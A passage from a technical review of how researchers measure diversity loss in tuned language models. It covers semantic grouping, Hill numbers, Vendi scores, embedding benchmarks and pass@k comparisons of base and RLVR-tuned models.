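Wu and colleagues interpret low answer-level entropy as a sign of mode collapse. That reading is doubtful here, because most of these problems have one right answer and a perfect model would have an entropy of zero. Suppose a model gives the right answer half the time and ten wrong answers 5% of the time each, for an answer-level entropy of 1.84. If tuning raises the right answer to 80% and lowers each wrong one to 2%, the entropy falls to 0.96, about the same proportional drop as ProRL's, even though no mode has disappeared.

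Accuracy rose in all five models, so some of the fall in entropy must have come from wrong answers becoming rarer. Entropy alone can't show whether tuning also removed correct approaches. Testing that would require discarding the wrong outputs and grouping the rest by method, as Yu and colleagues did with solution strategies, or following correct solutions over thousands of samples, as Wu and colleagues did in a separate experiment.

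### Claims in open-ended text

Long texts are harder to group because two of them rarely entail each other. If each of 100 essays forms its own group, the semantic entropy is ln 100, or 4.61, whichever model wrote them. Farquhar and colleagues had this problem with biographies, where one regenerated sentence might describe a person's family and the next their profession. They broke the text into single claims and tested each one separately.

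Wright and colleagues treated claims as modes on a much larger scale. They gave 27 instruction-tuned models 200 prompts, such as a request for an essay, on each of 155 topics. The models answered each prompt twice, once from memory and once with passages from a web search added to the prompt. A language model split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims. For each topic, the researchers calculated the Hill number of order 1, using rarefaction to compare the samples at equal coverage.

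Among models released since late 2022, newer ones generally made more varied claims than older ones, except in the Qwen family. GPT-5, the most diverse model, had an effective number of claims more than five times that of GPT-4o. Adding search results raised the effective number by about 660 on average, from a starting point of about 940.

Even so, every model was less diverse than the researchers' baseline, the text of up to 40 Google results for each topic. The baseline averaged 3,110 effective claims per topic and GPT-5 averaged 2,621, so search was 18.7% more diverse than GPT-5. University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), a news article about the study, describes GPT-5 as at least 18.7% less varied than Google, but by these averages GPT-5 was 15.7% less diverse. The true gap is probably larger, because the search samples often had lower coverage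 than the models' samples and the researchers could not raise it to match.

Larger models were less diverse. Medium-sized models averaged about 910 effective claims; small models had about 220 more, and large models about 190 fewer. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorise more of their training text, which narrows what they write on a given topic. Another possible explanation is that small models invent more claims. The Hill number counts false claims the same as true ones, much as answer-level entropy counts wrong answers.

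The study is strong evidence about what users of chat models read, but it provides little evidence about tuning, because it included no base models and each new release may have changed the pretraining data, the tuning and the length of the answers at once. The 1.7 million responses also work out to one per prompt in each setting, so the measured variety comes partly from the 200 prompts and not only from repeated sampling. A model that always gave the same answer to the same prompt could still score well if its answers to different prompts differed.

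### Stories by base models and tuned models

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) compares base models with their instruction-tuned versions, using Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion. Each model wrote stories that began "Once upon a time". Another language model then described each story in eight words, one each for its summary, main character, location, genre, narrative structure, cultural context, worldbuilding and imagery. The researchers calculated the entropy of the words for each attribute and averaged the eight results.

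Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger instruction-tuned models usually wrote less varied stories, so the gap widened with size. Asking the tuned models to write as many as 32 deliberately different stories in one conversation increased variety more than asking them to brainstorm ideas before writing. With Llama models, writing several stories together also stopped variety from falling as model size increased. Neither approach made the tuned models' stories as varied as the base models'.

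Wright and colleagues also found less diversity in larger tuned models, but they had no base models for comparison, so large models could be less diverse even without tuning. Springer and colleagues' results suggest that the tuning causes the lower diversity, at least for stories.

They trace it to the examples used in supervised fine-tuning, which cover a narrower range than the pretraining data. Large models fit those examples more closely and so copy more of their narrowness. In a controlled test, the researchers fine-tuned a 2.5-billion-parameter model on sets of about 200,000 short stories covering 5, 14 or 48 topics. The fewer topics the training stories covered, the fewer the model used afterwards.

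Fine-tuning another model of that size on ordinary instruction data lowered the average entropy from 8.56 to 6.88. If these figures are in bits, which the paper uses elsewhere, the effective number of words for a typical attribute fell from about 380 to about 120.

The researchers then tried to protect the choice of meaning while letting fine-tuning change everything else. They pretrained a model to write a few tags, such as a topic or a location, before each passage of text. During fine-tuning they kept the tags in the examples but excluded them from the training signal. The resulting model had an entropy of 8.30, close to the ordinary base model's 8.56. Most of the entropy lost in ordinary fine-tuning therefore seems to come from less variety in what the stories are about rather than in how they are told.

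These scores are imperfect measures of modes. They average over separate attributes, so they can't show how a model combines them. A model that uses ten heroes and ten villages equally often has an entropy of 2.30 for each attribute, whether it mixes them freely into 100 pairings or always places each hero in the same village. Single-word labels can also make synonyms such as "forest" and "woods" look like different modes. Some of the base models' variety is also of little use, since many of their outputs were low quality or off topic.

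### Physicists who never come up

With a list of possible answers, researchers can see which ones are missing as well as which appear. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked ten tuned models about well-known members of six professions. They used six formats, from naming someone to writing a poem about them, and collected 100 outputs for each prompt from each model. Then they checked the names against Wikipedia's lists.

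In 6,000 outputs, the ten models together named 70 of the 1,077 physicists on the list, or about 6%, so no single model named more than 70. When asked for a short article about a well-known physicist, Llama 4 wrote about Stephen Hawking 100 times out of 100.

The percentage depends heavily on the list. The models named 121 composers and 70 physicists, but they covered only 2% of the composers because Wikipedia lists almost 5,000. The lists also contain many people whom few readers would call well known, so most of the missing 94% are not answers that a good model should have given often. The study included no base models, so it can't show that tuning removed any of the missing names.

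The Hawking result is more informative. By the rule of three, the combined probability of all other physicists on that prompt is below 3%, with 95% confidence. That bound still allows about 80 other physicists to be above the threshold of 0.000366. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated the request with a growing list of names to avoid, Llama 4 gave 58 valid names in 100 rounds, so it could still produce those names. Their probabilities under the original prompt remain unknown, because ruling out Hawking in the prompt changes the distribution.

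Kirsten and colleagues also asked models to prove nine mathematical results, ten times each. For the theorem that there are infinitely many primes, the models kept giving Euclid's classic proof, even though mathematicians have published at least 200 others. Grouping outputs by final conclusion, as Wu and colleagues did, would have hidden this repetition.

### When the grouping is wrong

No grouping rule is correct for every purpose, and even a sensible rule can group particular answers wrongly. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model dated the launch of a television service sometimes to "1 October 1998" and sometimes to "1998". The method put these answers in separate groups because the full date entails the year but the year doesn't entail the full date. It therefore wrongly flagged the model as uncertain, although most readers would say the answers agree.

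Finer groups always give at least as many modes as coarser ones, and they can change the result of a comparison. Suppose each of the base model's ten plots has three equally common endings, while each of Model B's five plots has only one. Tuning has then cut the effective number of modes from 10 to 5 if samples are grouped by plot, but from 30 to 5 if they are grouped by plot and ending. Both figures are correct, so a report of a loss should state the grouping rule as well as the threshold.

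#### Merges and splits

A wrong merge can hide a mode while barely changing the usual statistics. If the judge mistakes one of Model A's rare plots for the dominant one, the number of plots falls from 10 to 9, but the Hill number of order 1 falls only from 1.22 to 1.20, and the Hill number of order 2 stays at 1.06. Collecting more stories won't help if the judge makes the same mistake with every story that has that plot. Wrong merges are a particular risk in tuned models with one dominant mode, because nearly every comparison is with an output from that mode.

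Wrong splits have the opposite effect, and they accumulate as the sample grows. If a judge fails to match 1% of outputs to their groups, a sample of 100 contains about one false mode and a sample of 10,000 may contain about 100.

The order of the samples can also change the number of groups. To save time, Farquhar and colleagues compare each new answer with only one member of each existing group. This works if sameness is transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Real judgements sometimes break this rule. Suppose the judge matches A with B and B with C, but not A with C. If B comes first, A and C both join it, giving one group. If A comes first, B joins it, but C starts a second group because it doesn't match A.

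Wright and colleagues compared each claim with the six most similar earlier claims and let it join a group if it matched any one of that group's members among the six. This produces more matches but can link claims into long chains whose ends have little in common, so they used a second program to break up groups of more than 100 claims.

#### How the studies checked their groups

Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 answers by hand and found that their entailment judge was right 92.7% of the time on trivia questions and 95.5% on questions about a supplied text. Ten answers to a trivia question form 45 pairs, so a 7.3% error rate would mean about three wrong pairs. That rate may be low enough for ranking questions by uncertainty, but it is high for a study of modes that appear only once or twice.

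Wright and colleagues first had people rate a few hundred examples, then used a language model that agreed reasonably well with them to rate 15,000 more. The groups scored 4.17 out of 5 for cohesion. But in about 14% of checks, a claim left on its own belonged in the group it was checked against. Such errors inflate the effective number of claims. The cohesion score is also lenient, because a group can get the top score if all its claims share at least one piece of information, even if they differ on others.

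The researchers also tried grouping claims by the similarity of their embeddings alone. This reduced missed matches to 0.4% but lowered cohesion to 3.48, so there were fewer wrong splits but more wrong merges. For instance, the claim that Claude Shannon is the father of information theory has a similarity of 0.94 to the claim that he is not.

Names are much easier to group. In Kirsten and colleagues' study, two authors labelled 50 outputs about people and 50 proofs, and their final labels matched the automatic ones every time. With only 50 outputs about people, the true error rate for that group could still be as high as 6%, but there is no sign that grouping errors explain the missing physicists.

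When comparing a base model with its tuned version, it matters more that the judge's error rates are equal for the two models than that they are low. Base models drift off topic and leave sentences unfinished, which makes it harder for a judge to find entailment. If the judge wrongly splits more of the base model's outputs into separate groups, tuning will seem to have removed modes that never existed. Checking the judge on only one model's outputs would miss this, so an experimenter needs to label a sample from each.

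### What 32 or 200 samples can show

The table shows the highest probability, at 95% confidence, that a mode could still have if it never appears among the samples. The bound assumes perfect grouping and applies to a single mode chosen in advance.

| Study | Outputs sampled | Upper bound on the mode's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues | 10 per question | 26% |
| Wu and colleagues, entropy experiment | 32 per problem | 9% |
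| Kirsten and colleagues, people | 100 per prompt | 3% |
| Wright and colleagues | 200 per topic in each setting | 1.5% |

For Wright and colleagues, the bound applies to the average chance that a response contains the claim, taken over all 200 prompts.

These bounds are 40 to 700 times as high as the threshold of 0.000366. If the base model uses a particular method to solve a problem 5% of the time, tuning might reduce that rate to 0.1%, which is still above the threshold, or to one in a billion, which is a loss for any practical purpose. A set of 32 samples from the tuned model will miss the method about 97% of the time in the first case and virtually always in the second. A set of 32 from the base model will also miss it 19% of the time, and a 95% chance of seeing it there would take 59 samples.

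Samples of this size can detect large shifts between common modes. If 16 of 32 base outputs share one plot and none of the 32 tuned outputs do, that plot has become much rarer.

Averages over many prompts are more precise still. Wu and colleagues' five sets contain about 1,500 problems, so chance is unlikely to explain the large falls in average answer-level entropy. The true falls may be somewhat larger than reported, because small samples underestimate entropy more for the starting models, which are more diverse. But adding more problems doesn't make a particular missing answer easier to find, because each problem has its own set of modes and each mode still has only 32 chances to appear.

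## What embedding-based diversity scores measure

Embedding-based scores assign each pair of outputs a degree of similarity and combine these similarities into one number. Grouping outputs by meaning instead requires a yes-or-no judgement about whether two outputs are the same, and errors in that judgement distort counts of rare modes the most.

### Similarity as an angle

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers, typically a few hundred to a few thousand, that a separate neural network computes from a text. Developers train the network so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two texts treats their lists as vectors and takes the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

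The simplest score is the mean pairwise distance, the average of 1 − cosine similarity over all pairs of outputs. Suppose two stories have a cosine similarity of 1 if they share a plot and 0 if they don't. The score is then the chance that two stories have different plots. It is 0.9 for the base model, which has ten equally likely plots; 0.8 for Model B, which has lost five of them; and 0.059 for Model A, which has kept all ten but writes one of them 97% of the time.

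Under these ideal conditions, the mean pairwise distance equals 1 − 1/D₂, where D₂ is the Hill number of order 2. It carries the same information as D₂ but on a less convenient scale, because going from 10 equally likely modes to 1,000 raises it only from 0.9 to 0.999. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2023) criticised average dissimilarity for flattening out in this way and proposed a similarity-based score that works as an effective number.

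### The Vendi score

To calculate the Vendi score of n outputs, put their similarities in a square table K, where the entry in row i and column j is the similarity between outputs i and j. Then divide every entry by n. For cosine similarity, the resulting matrix has n eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ, which are never negative and add up to one. Each eigenvalue is roughly the share of the sample that lies along one independent direction. The eigenvalues can therefore take the place of mode probabilities in the formula for entropy:

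Vendi score = exp(−(λ₁ ln λ₁ + … + λₙ ln λₙ))

The score equals the Hill number of order 1 if stories have a cosine of 1 within a plot and 0 between plots. When the stories are sorted by plot, K has square blocks of ones along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The block for a plot with M stories has a single nonzero eigenvalue, M, because multiplying the block by a column of M ones gives a column of Ms. Dividing by n gives M/n, the plot's share of the sample. The nonzero eigenvalues of K/n are therefore the sample shares, and the exponential of their entropy is the sample's effective number of modes. If the shares match the true probabilities, the score is 10 for the base model, 1.22 for Model A and 5 for Model B.

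Pasarkar and Dieng proved this correspondence and used it to define Vendi scores of other orders by putting the eigenvalues into the Hill formula. The order-2 score can be computed without eigenvalues, since it equals one divided by the average squared similarity over all pairs, including each output paired with itself. The order-0 score counts the nonzero eigenvalues. It is useless for most text because two stories with the same plot but different wording have slightly different embeddings, so each adds a nonzero eigenvalue.

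### When modes resemble one another

Stories written for the same prompt share a language, a format and often a subject, so their embeddings are far from orthogonal. Suppose the embeddings of any two stories with different plots have a cosine similarity of 0.8. For m equally likely plots, the largest eigenvalue is (1 + 0.8 × (m − 1))/m, and the other m − 1 eigenvalues are each 0.2/m.

With ten plots, one eigenvalue is 0.82 and the other nine are 0.02 each, so the Vendi score is 2.38. With five plots, one is 0.84 and the other four are 0.04 each, so the score is 1.94. Losing half the plots lowers the score by 19%, compared with 50% when the plots were completely dissimilar.

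The next table gives the scores at a cosine of 0.8, using the exact probabilities and assuming that stories with the same plot are identical.

| | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi, order 0.1 | Vendi, order 0.5 | Vendi, order 1 | Vendi, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.18 | 8.8 | 4.7 | 2.38 | 1.48 |
| Model A | 0.012 | 6.6 | 1.6 | 1.08 | 1.02 |
| Model B | 0.16 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 1.94 | 1.40 |

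Only the score of order 0.1 puts Model A, which has kept every plot, above Model B, which has lost five, and its success in detecting the lost modes depends on the assumption of identical wording. A hundred stories with the same plot, worded differently enough that every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.8, have a Vendi score of 4.09 at order 1, compared with 2.38 for ten plots without any variation in wording. At order 0.1, the score for the hundred stories rises to 84, because a low order gives more weight to small differences in phrasing as well as to rare plots.

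The score can't exceed the number of outputs, n, because there are only n eigenvalues. An effective number calculated from counts has the same limit. Rare modes barely affect the score. Suppose 999 stories are spread evenly over ten plots, one more story has an eleventh, and the cosine between different plots is always 0.8. The eleventh plot raises the order-1 score from 2.380 to 2.383, a change of 0.0014 in entropy. Friedman and Dieng cite a proof that the sampling error in this entropy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, which is about 0.03 for 1,000 outputs, ignoring a constant factor.

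### Tests with planted modes

Friedman and Dieng tested the Vendi score on data with known modes. In one test, they drew sets of 500 examples from between one and ten classes, using either images of handwritten digits or sentences from different genres. They used simple similarity measures, comparing pixels for the images and counting shared word sequences for the sentences. The score rose with every added genre, but for digits it rose steadily only up to six classes and then fluctuated, so it could not reliably distinguish six digits from ten. In both cases, it followed the number of classes more closely than average dissimilarity did.

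They also found a case where average dissimilarity was badly misleading. One of eight molecule generators had a high average dissimilarity, 0.871, but the lowest Vendi score, 251, while the others scored between 475 and 537. It was producing clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules, and pairs within those clusters were too small a share of all pairs to lower the average much.

Another of their experiments shows that a lower Vendi score doesn't imply a lost mode. They compared two image generators that were trained on a dataset with 1,000 known classes and produced all of them. The original data had a Vendi score of 944, and the generators scored 867 and 747. The lower score is 21% below the original, a larger proportional drop than losing half the plots caused in the example above. Uneven class frequencies explain only a little of this drop, since the effective number of classes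 was 921 for that generator and 951 for the original data.

Pasarkar and Dieng came closer to testing for a single missing mode. They simulated a small molecule that spends about 1% of its time in one shape, removed that shape from the data, and compared Vendi scores before and after on 20,000 samples each. The scores of order 0.5 and 1 changed noticeably, but scores of very high or very low order hardly changed. The researchers suggest that low orders detect rare classes only when there is little variation within the common ones, and language-model outputs nearly always have such variation. The test also used a similarity function designed for the molecule's geometry, whereas a general-purpose sentence embedding may not separate two story plots nearly as well.

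Nielsen, Pasarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology*, simulated virus evolution in which one type takes over a diverse population, a useful analogy for Model A. They started with 100 varied sequences and replaced more and more of them with copies of a single one. As the copies spread, the mean pairwise difference sometimes rose and sometimes fell, while a Vendi score of very low order fell consistently.

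### Benchmarks for text

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, made an early attempt to test diversity measures on sets of texts with known levels of diversity. They produced these sets by varying the sampling temperature and by asking crowd workers to write more diverse and less diverse sets. Neither method isolates the number of modes. Raising the temperature, for example, flattens the whole distribution, including variation in wording, without adding a mode.

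*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that separates three components of diversity. Variety is the number of categories, balance is how evenly the texts are spread over them, and disparity is how much the categories differ. In tuned models, losing modes reduces variety, while reweighting them changes balance.

The researchers built sequences of five datasets in which only one component changed, with 10,000 items in each dataset. For variety, the number of categories rose from 10 to 50 in steps of ten. For balance, the same 50 categories started out equally common and became less even until one category had half the items. One version of the benchmark used artificial points in a 384-dimensional space, and the other used Wikipedia sentences, with article topics as the categories. The researchers then checked whether each of 21 measures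 ordered the five datasets correctly, using a rank correlation that is 1 for a perfect ordering and −1 for a reversed one.

On the Wikipedia sentences, graph entropy had the highest average correlation over the three components, at 0.88. It converts each text's distances to all the others into shares of their total, then adds up the entropies of those shares. The Vendi score of order 1 averaged 0.77. Mean pairwise distance, the most widely used measure, did well on the artificial points, but its average correlation fell by about half on real sentences, and Su and colleagues advise against it.

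None of the benchmark's 21 measures responded to one component alone, even on the artificial points. To qualify, a measure needed a correlation of at least 0.9 with one component and no more than 0.2, in either direction, with each of the other two. A fall in any of these scores could therefore reflect fewer modes, less even modes or modes that are closer together.

The results also depended on the embedding model. Mean pairwise distance captured both variety and balance poorly with one model, both reasonably well with a second, and balance well but variety poorly with a third. As expected, an embedding model trained to detect writing style did not capture differences in topic at all.

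The benchmark has its own weaknesses. One of the researchers checked 750 of the Wikipedia sentences and found that about 18% did not fit their assigned topic. The test for variety uses equally common categories and removes at least ten at a time, so the smallest category makes up 2% of the data. Even a measure that ranks the test's datasets perfectly may fail to detect the loss of a single mode whose probability is 0.001.

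#### A warning about error bars

The bootstrap, the most common way to estimate a statistic's margin of error, biases these scores downward. It draws new samples from the original one with replacement and measures how much the statistic varies between them. Drawing with replacement duplicates some outputs and omits others, which lowers diversity. If 100 outputs are wholly dissimilar, their Vendi score of order 2 is 100, but a bootstrap sample of them scores only about 50. A model with a few very common modes is hardly affected, because its outputs already repeat. The bootstrap would therefore make a diverse base model look more like its tuned version.

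Boussioux, Zhao and Cho (2026), in *One Tool, One Taste?*, avoided the bootstrap for this reason when they measured the visual variety of 73 websites that students had built with an AI tool. The order-2 Vendi score was 12.0. There is no standard margin of error for this score, and the interval depended on the method. Leaving out one site at a time gave a 95% confidence interval of 9.1 to 15.0, while repeatedly drawing 66 of the 73 without replacement gave a range of 11.0 to 12.8.

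### The Artificial Hivemind

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) make the best-known embedding-based claim that language models' responses are alike in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected about 26,000 open-ended questions that people had asked a chatbot, selected 100, and sampled 50 responses to each from more than 70 models, 25 of which they describe in detail. They sampled at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9 and compared the responses using an OpenAI embedding model.

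In 79% of cases, a model's responses to one question had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Randomly paired responses from the whole collection had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2. Responses from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models gave the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. The researchers then tried min-p sampling, which sets its cutoff for unlikely tokens according to the model's confidence. This allowed them to raise the temperature to 2. They report that 61.2% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

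The main difficulty is interpreting a cosine similarity of 0.8. Random pairs of responses mostly answer different questions, so they share neither topic nor format. The current version of the paper describes them as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) constructs a stricter comparison from the original responses of 43 models. It uses pairs that answer the same question with different ideas, identified either by clustering the embeddings or by having a language model label the idea in each response.

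Such pairs had a median cosine of 0.72 by the first method and 0.70 by the second, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Much of the similarity that Jiang and colleagues measured therefore comes from answering the same question. Some of it does not, since 61.2% is two to three times as high as the rate for different ideas. (The ratio is rough. Jiang and colleagues call the 61.2% a share of pairs, but the accompanying chart seems to count questions by their average similarity.)

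Based on these medians, a more realistic cosine between plots in the worked example is 0.7. Ten equally likely plots then have a Vendi score of 3.24 and five have a score of 2.42, so losing half the plots lowers the score by about a quarter.

#### One river and a long tail

Jiang and colleagues illustrated their claim with responses to a request for a metaphor about time. They reduced the embeddings to two dimensions and saw two clusters, one around "time is a river" and the other "time is a weaver". When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated this with 15 newer models and 12 topics, two dimensions captured only 25% to 41% of the variation in the embeddings, so the two-dimensional plots left out most of the structure.

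They also had a language model label what time was compared to in 2,150 of the original responses. Rivers appeared in 90.2% of them and weaving in 3.3%. The rest of the 144 comparisons formed a long tail. This distribution is much closer to Model A, which has one dominant mode and many rare ones, than to a model with two modes left. Part of the tail came from responses that listed many metaphors instead of choosing one. The labels also cover a pool of models, so they don't show that each model has a long tail of its own.

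A further experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues shows that an embedding score can change a lot without a matching change in the number of modes. They reworded the requests, for example by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. Their main score, the effective rank, is closely related to the Vendi score and measures variation around the average embedding. Under the poet prompt, it rose from 17.4 to 28.9 within models and from 43.7 to 120.2 across the pooled responses. The effective number of ideas, based on a language model's labels, rose from 3.34 to 3.99, a difference that chance could easily explain. Many responses to the reworded prompts were too unusual to label, so the number of ideas may have risen more than this.

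Neither study measured the effect of tuning. Jiang and colleagues did not compare tuned models with their base versions, and they leave open whether the repetition comes from pretraining data, tuning or something else. They also did not collect human answers, which might be repetitive too, because people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Their samples of 50 can't rule out an unseen mode with a probability of up to 6%, and top-p truncation at 0.9 may have kept rarer modes out of the samples.

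### What the scores can say about support

Embedding scores have several advantages over grouping. Boussioux and colleagues tried 60 settings of a clustering program on the same 73 websites and got between 3 and 12 clusters, whereas the Vendi score didn't require them to choose such settings. Graded similarity can also reflect that two stories about lost dogs are less varied than one about a lost dog and one about a bank robbery. The Vendi score is also quick to compute, taking about a third of a second for 10,000 embedded texts in Su and colleagues' tests. Those texts form about 50 million pairs, far too many for a language model to judge one by one.

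Embedding-based diversity scores are most useful for comparing sets of outputs under matched conditions, such as those from a base model and its tuned version with the same prompts, embedding model, sampling settings and number of outputs. Nielsen and colleagues, for instance, calculated their scores on subsets of 100 sequences because the number of sequences available varied from week to week. Output length and quality also need checking. Friedman and Dieng warn that random noise can get a high score, so a base model that drifts off topic may score higher than its useful variety warrants. With these precautions, a large fall in the score is good evidence that typical outputs have become more alike.

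The score gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the number of modes. A single plot told in varied wording can score 4.09, which is higher than the 2.38 that ten plots can score when they resemble one another. The score also doesn't depend on which modes are present. If tuning replaced all ten of the base model's plots with ten new ones that were just as likely and just as similar to one another, the score would stay the same.

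Embeddings can help more with lost modes when an experimenter uses them to compare outputs from the base and tuned models directly. For each base output, a program can find the most similar tuned output. Base outputs with no close match are candidates for lost modes, and there may be few enough for someone to read. Some will lack a match only by chance, so the experimenter has to estimate their probability under the tuned model or draw many more samples from it.

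## What very large sampling budgets show on checkable tasks

Drawing many more samples is practical when a program can check the answers. On mathematics, coding and puzzle problems, researchers have drawn up to 16,384 answers per problem from a model before and after RLVR and compared which problems each version solved at least once.

### Estimating pass@k

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The experimenter doesn't know p, and replacing it with the observed share of correct answers gives a result that is too low on average. The standard estimator avoids this. Draw n answers, where n is at least k, and count the correct ones, c. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k of the n answers. Of those choices, C(n − c, k) contain only wrong answers, so

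pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Any k of the n answers are independent attempts, so they are all wrong with probability (1 − p)^k. The fraction in the formula is the share of k-answer subsets that contain only wrong answers, so its expected value is also (1 − p)^k, which makes the estimator unbiased. With 2 correct answers out of 10, the formula gives a pass@5 of 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. Substituting 0.2 for p in 1 − (1 − p)^5 would give 0.67.

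When k equals n, the estimate for each problem is 1 if any answer is correct and 0 if none is, so the average over a set of problems is the share that the model solved at least once. Published curves often end at this point, where one lucky answer is enough to count a problem as solved.

### Why the curves cross

On a single problem, the model more likely to solve it in one sample has the higher pass@k at every k, so two pass@k curves can cross only when they average over several problems. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems with probability 0.1, and tuning raises one probability to 0.9 and lowers the other to 0.0001. The tuned model's average pass@1 is 0.45, compared with 0.1 for the base model. But the base model's average pass@k is higher from k = 7 onward, and at k = 64 it is 0.999, compared with 0.503 for the tuned model.

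The curves can cross even when no answer is lost. If tuning lowers the second probability to 0.01 instead, the base model still leads at k = 64, by 0.999 to 0.74, although both answers remain far above the threshold of 0.000366. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) likewise interprets crossovers as a sign of how training redistributes probability across prompts, not as an absolute limit on what a model can do. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* proves that the curves cross if and only if the losses reach the hardest problems and the test set covers those problems finely enough.

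### Base models ahead at large k

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found crossovers on many models and tasks. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 base models (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1-8B with versions tuned by RLVR. They sampled at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, drawing 128 answers per problem on most of the larger problem sets and 1,024 on two small sets of competition problems.

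The tuned models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k increased. On Minerva, a set that includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at k = 128. Results were similar on coding and visual problems, although most of the starting models there had already had some tuning.

Yue and colleagues also followed Qwen2.5-7B through training with GRPO on 2,000 mathematics problems, testing it on those problems and on 821 new ones:

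| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 on new problems came in the first 150 steps, and most of the fall in pass@256 came later. When the researchers compared six training algorithms, three of the tuned models had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model on the new problems, and all six did on MATH500, a standard set of 500 problems. The base model therefore does not always lead at large k, and its lead may depend on how long training continues.

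Lower entropy explains only part of the gap in pass@k between the base and tuned models. Raising the tuned model's temperature until its token-level entropy matched the base model's improved its pass@k slightly, but the base model stayed ahead. A KL penalty of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and lowered pass@128 considerably. Sampling 32 answers per prompt during training instead of 8 raised pass@128. This fits the theory that small groups of samples miss rare correct answers, but the run with 32 was also shorter, which may explain some of the improvement.

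Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 competition problems in AIME 2024, while its tuned version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a subset of about 50 coding problems, the tuned model failed four that the base model solved and solved one that the base model didn't. The researchers concluded that the base model already contains every reasoning path that the tuned model uses.

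Their other evidence for this was perplexity. They took two AIME problems, generated 16 answers to each with the tuned model, and scored these answers with the base model. Their perplexity was about the same as that of the base model's more typical answers. This suggests that the tuned model's solutions weren't new, at least on these two problems. This test can't show which of the base model's solutions the tuned model had stopped using, because that would require scoring the base model's answers with the tuned model.

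A smaller experiment in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) also found that tuning had mostly raised the probability of answers the base model could already give. It used 29 school mathematics problems that the base model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but that the tuned version got right. With 64 samples per problem, the base model solved all 29.

### Problems kept, lost and gained

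Wu and colleagues counted individual problems on a much larger scale. They sorted each problem into one of four categories:

- Preservation: both the starting model and the tuned model solve it.
- Shrinkage: only the starting model solves it.
- Expansion: only the tuned model solves it.
- Out of support: neither model solves it.

The main model studied was ProRL-1.5B, a small model that had gone through unusually long reinforcement learning. Its second version, ProRL-1.5B-v2, still solved 2,388 (93%) of the problems that its starting model had solved, but failed on the other 175. It also solved 48 that the starting model had not, and neither model solved another 793. The tuned models with 7 and 14 billion parameters retained between 97% and 99% of the problems that their starting models had solved.

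"Lost" here means that no correct answer appeared in the sample, so the threshold depends on the number of samples. For the models with up to 7 billion parameters, Wu and colleagues usually drew 8,192 samples per mathematics problem and 2,048 per problem in other subjects. By the rule of three, a lost answer's probability is probably below 0.000366 in mathematics but only below 0.0015 in other subjects. For the 14-billion-parameter models, they drew 4,096 and 1,024 samples, so an answer outside mathematics could have a probability of almost 0.003 and still count as lost. They drew the most samples, 16,384, for puzzles from a collection called Reasoning Gym, which these totals don't include.

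A difference of a few problems can look large when reported as a percentage. On AIME 2024, the first version of ProRL-1.5B solved 25 problems (83.3%) in 8,192 attempts, and its starting model solved 28 (93.3%).

#### Where gains appeared

On Reasoning Gym, the tuned model gained answers on a few kinds of puzzle and lost them on others, such as counting legs and working out family relationships. Wu and colleagues suggest that some gains came from combining steps the starting model could already do separately, and others from learning the required answer format.

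Answer format can distort these counts. The starting model sometimes wrote a palindrome as "k h g a g h k", which a checker that doesn't ignore spaces would mark wrong. Wu and colleagues rewrote the answer extraction to accept such variants. Otherwise, tuning would have seemed to add answers that the starting model was already giving.

They also offer a proof that RLVR cannot add answers to the empirical support. For updates that penalise wrong answers, their bound lets the probability of an output grow by a factor of up to e^(2ηTK), where η is the step size, T is the number of tokens and K is the number of training steps. They treat this factor as negligible because the starting probability is so small. But with η = 10⁻⁶, 5,000 tokens and 1,000 steps, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. That could raise an answer's probability from one in a million to one in 45, so the proof doesn't rule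 out gains in practice.

#### Supervised tuning and reinforcement learning

In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with either supervised fine-tuning or DAPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and tested each version with 256 samples per problem. Across six sets of mathematics problems, supervised fine-tuning gained 101 problems and lost 50, while DAPO gained 48 and lost 112. With a single attempt per problem on MATH500, however, DAPO solved 85.0% and supervised fine-tuning solved 78.2%.

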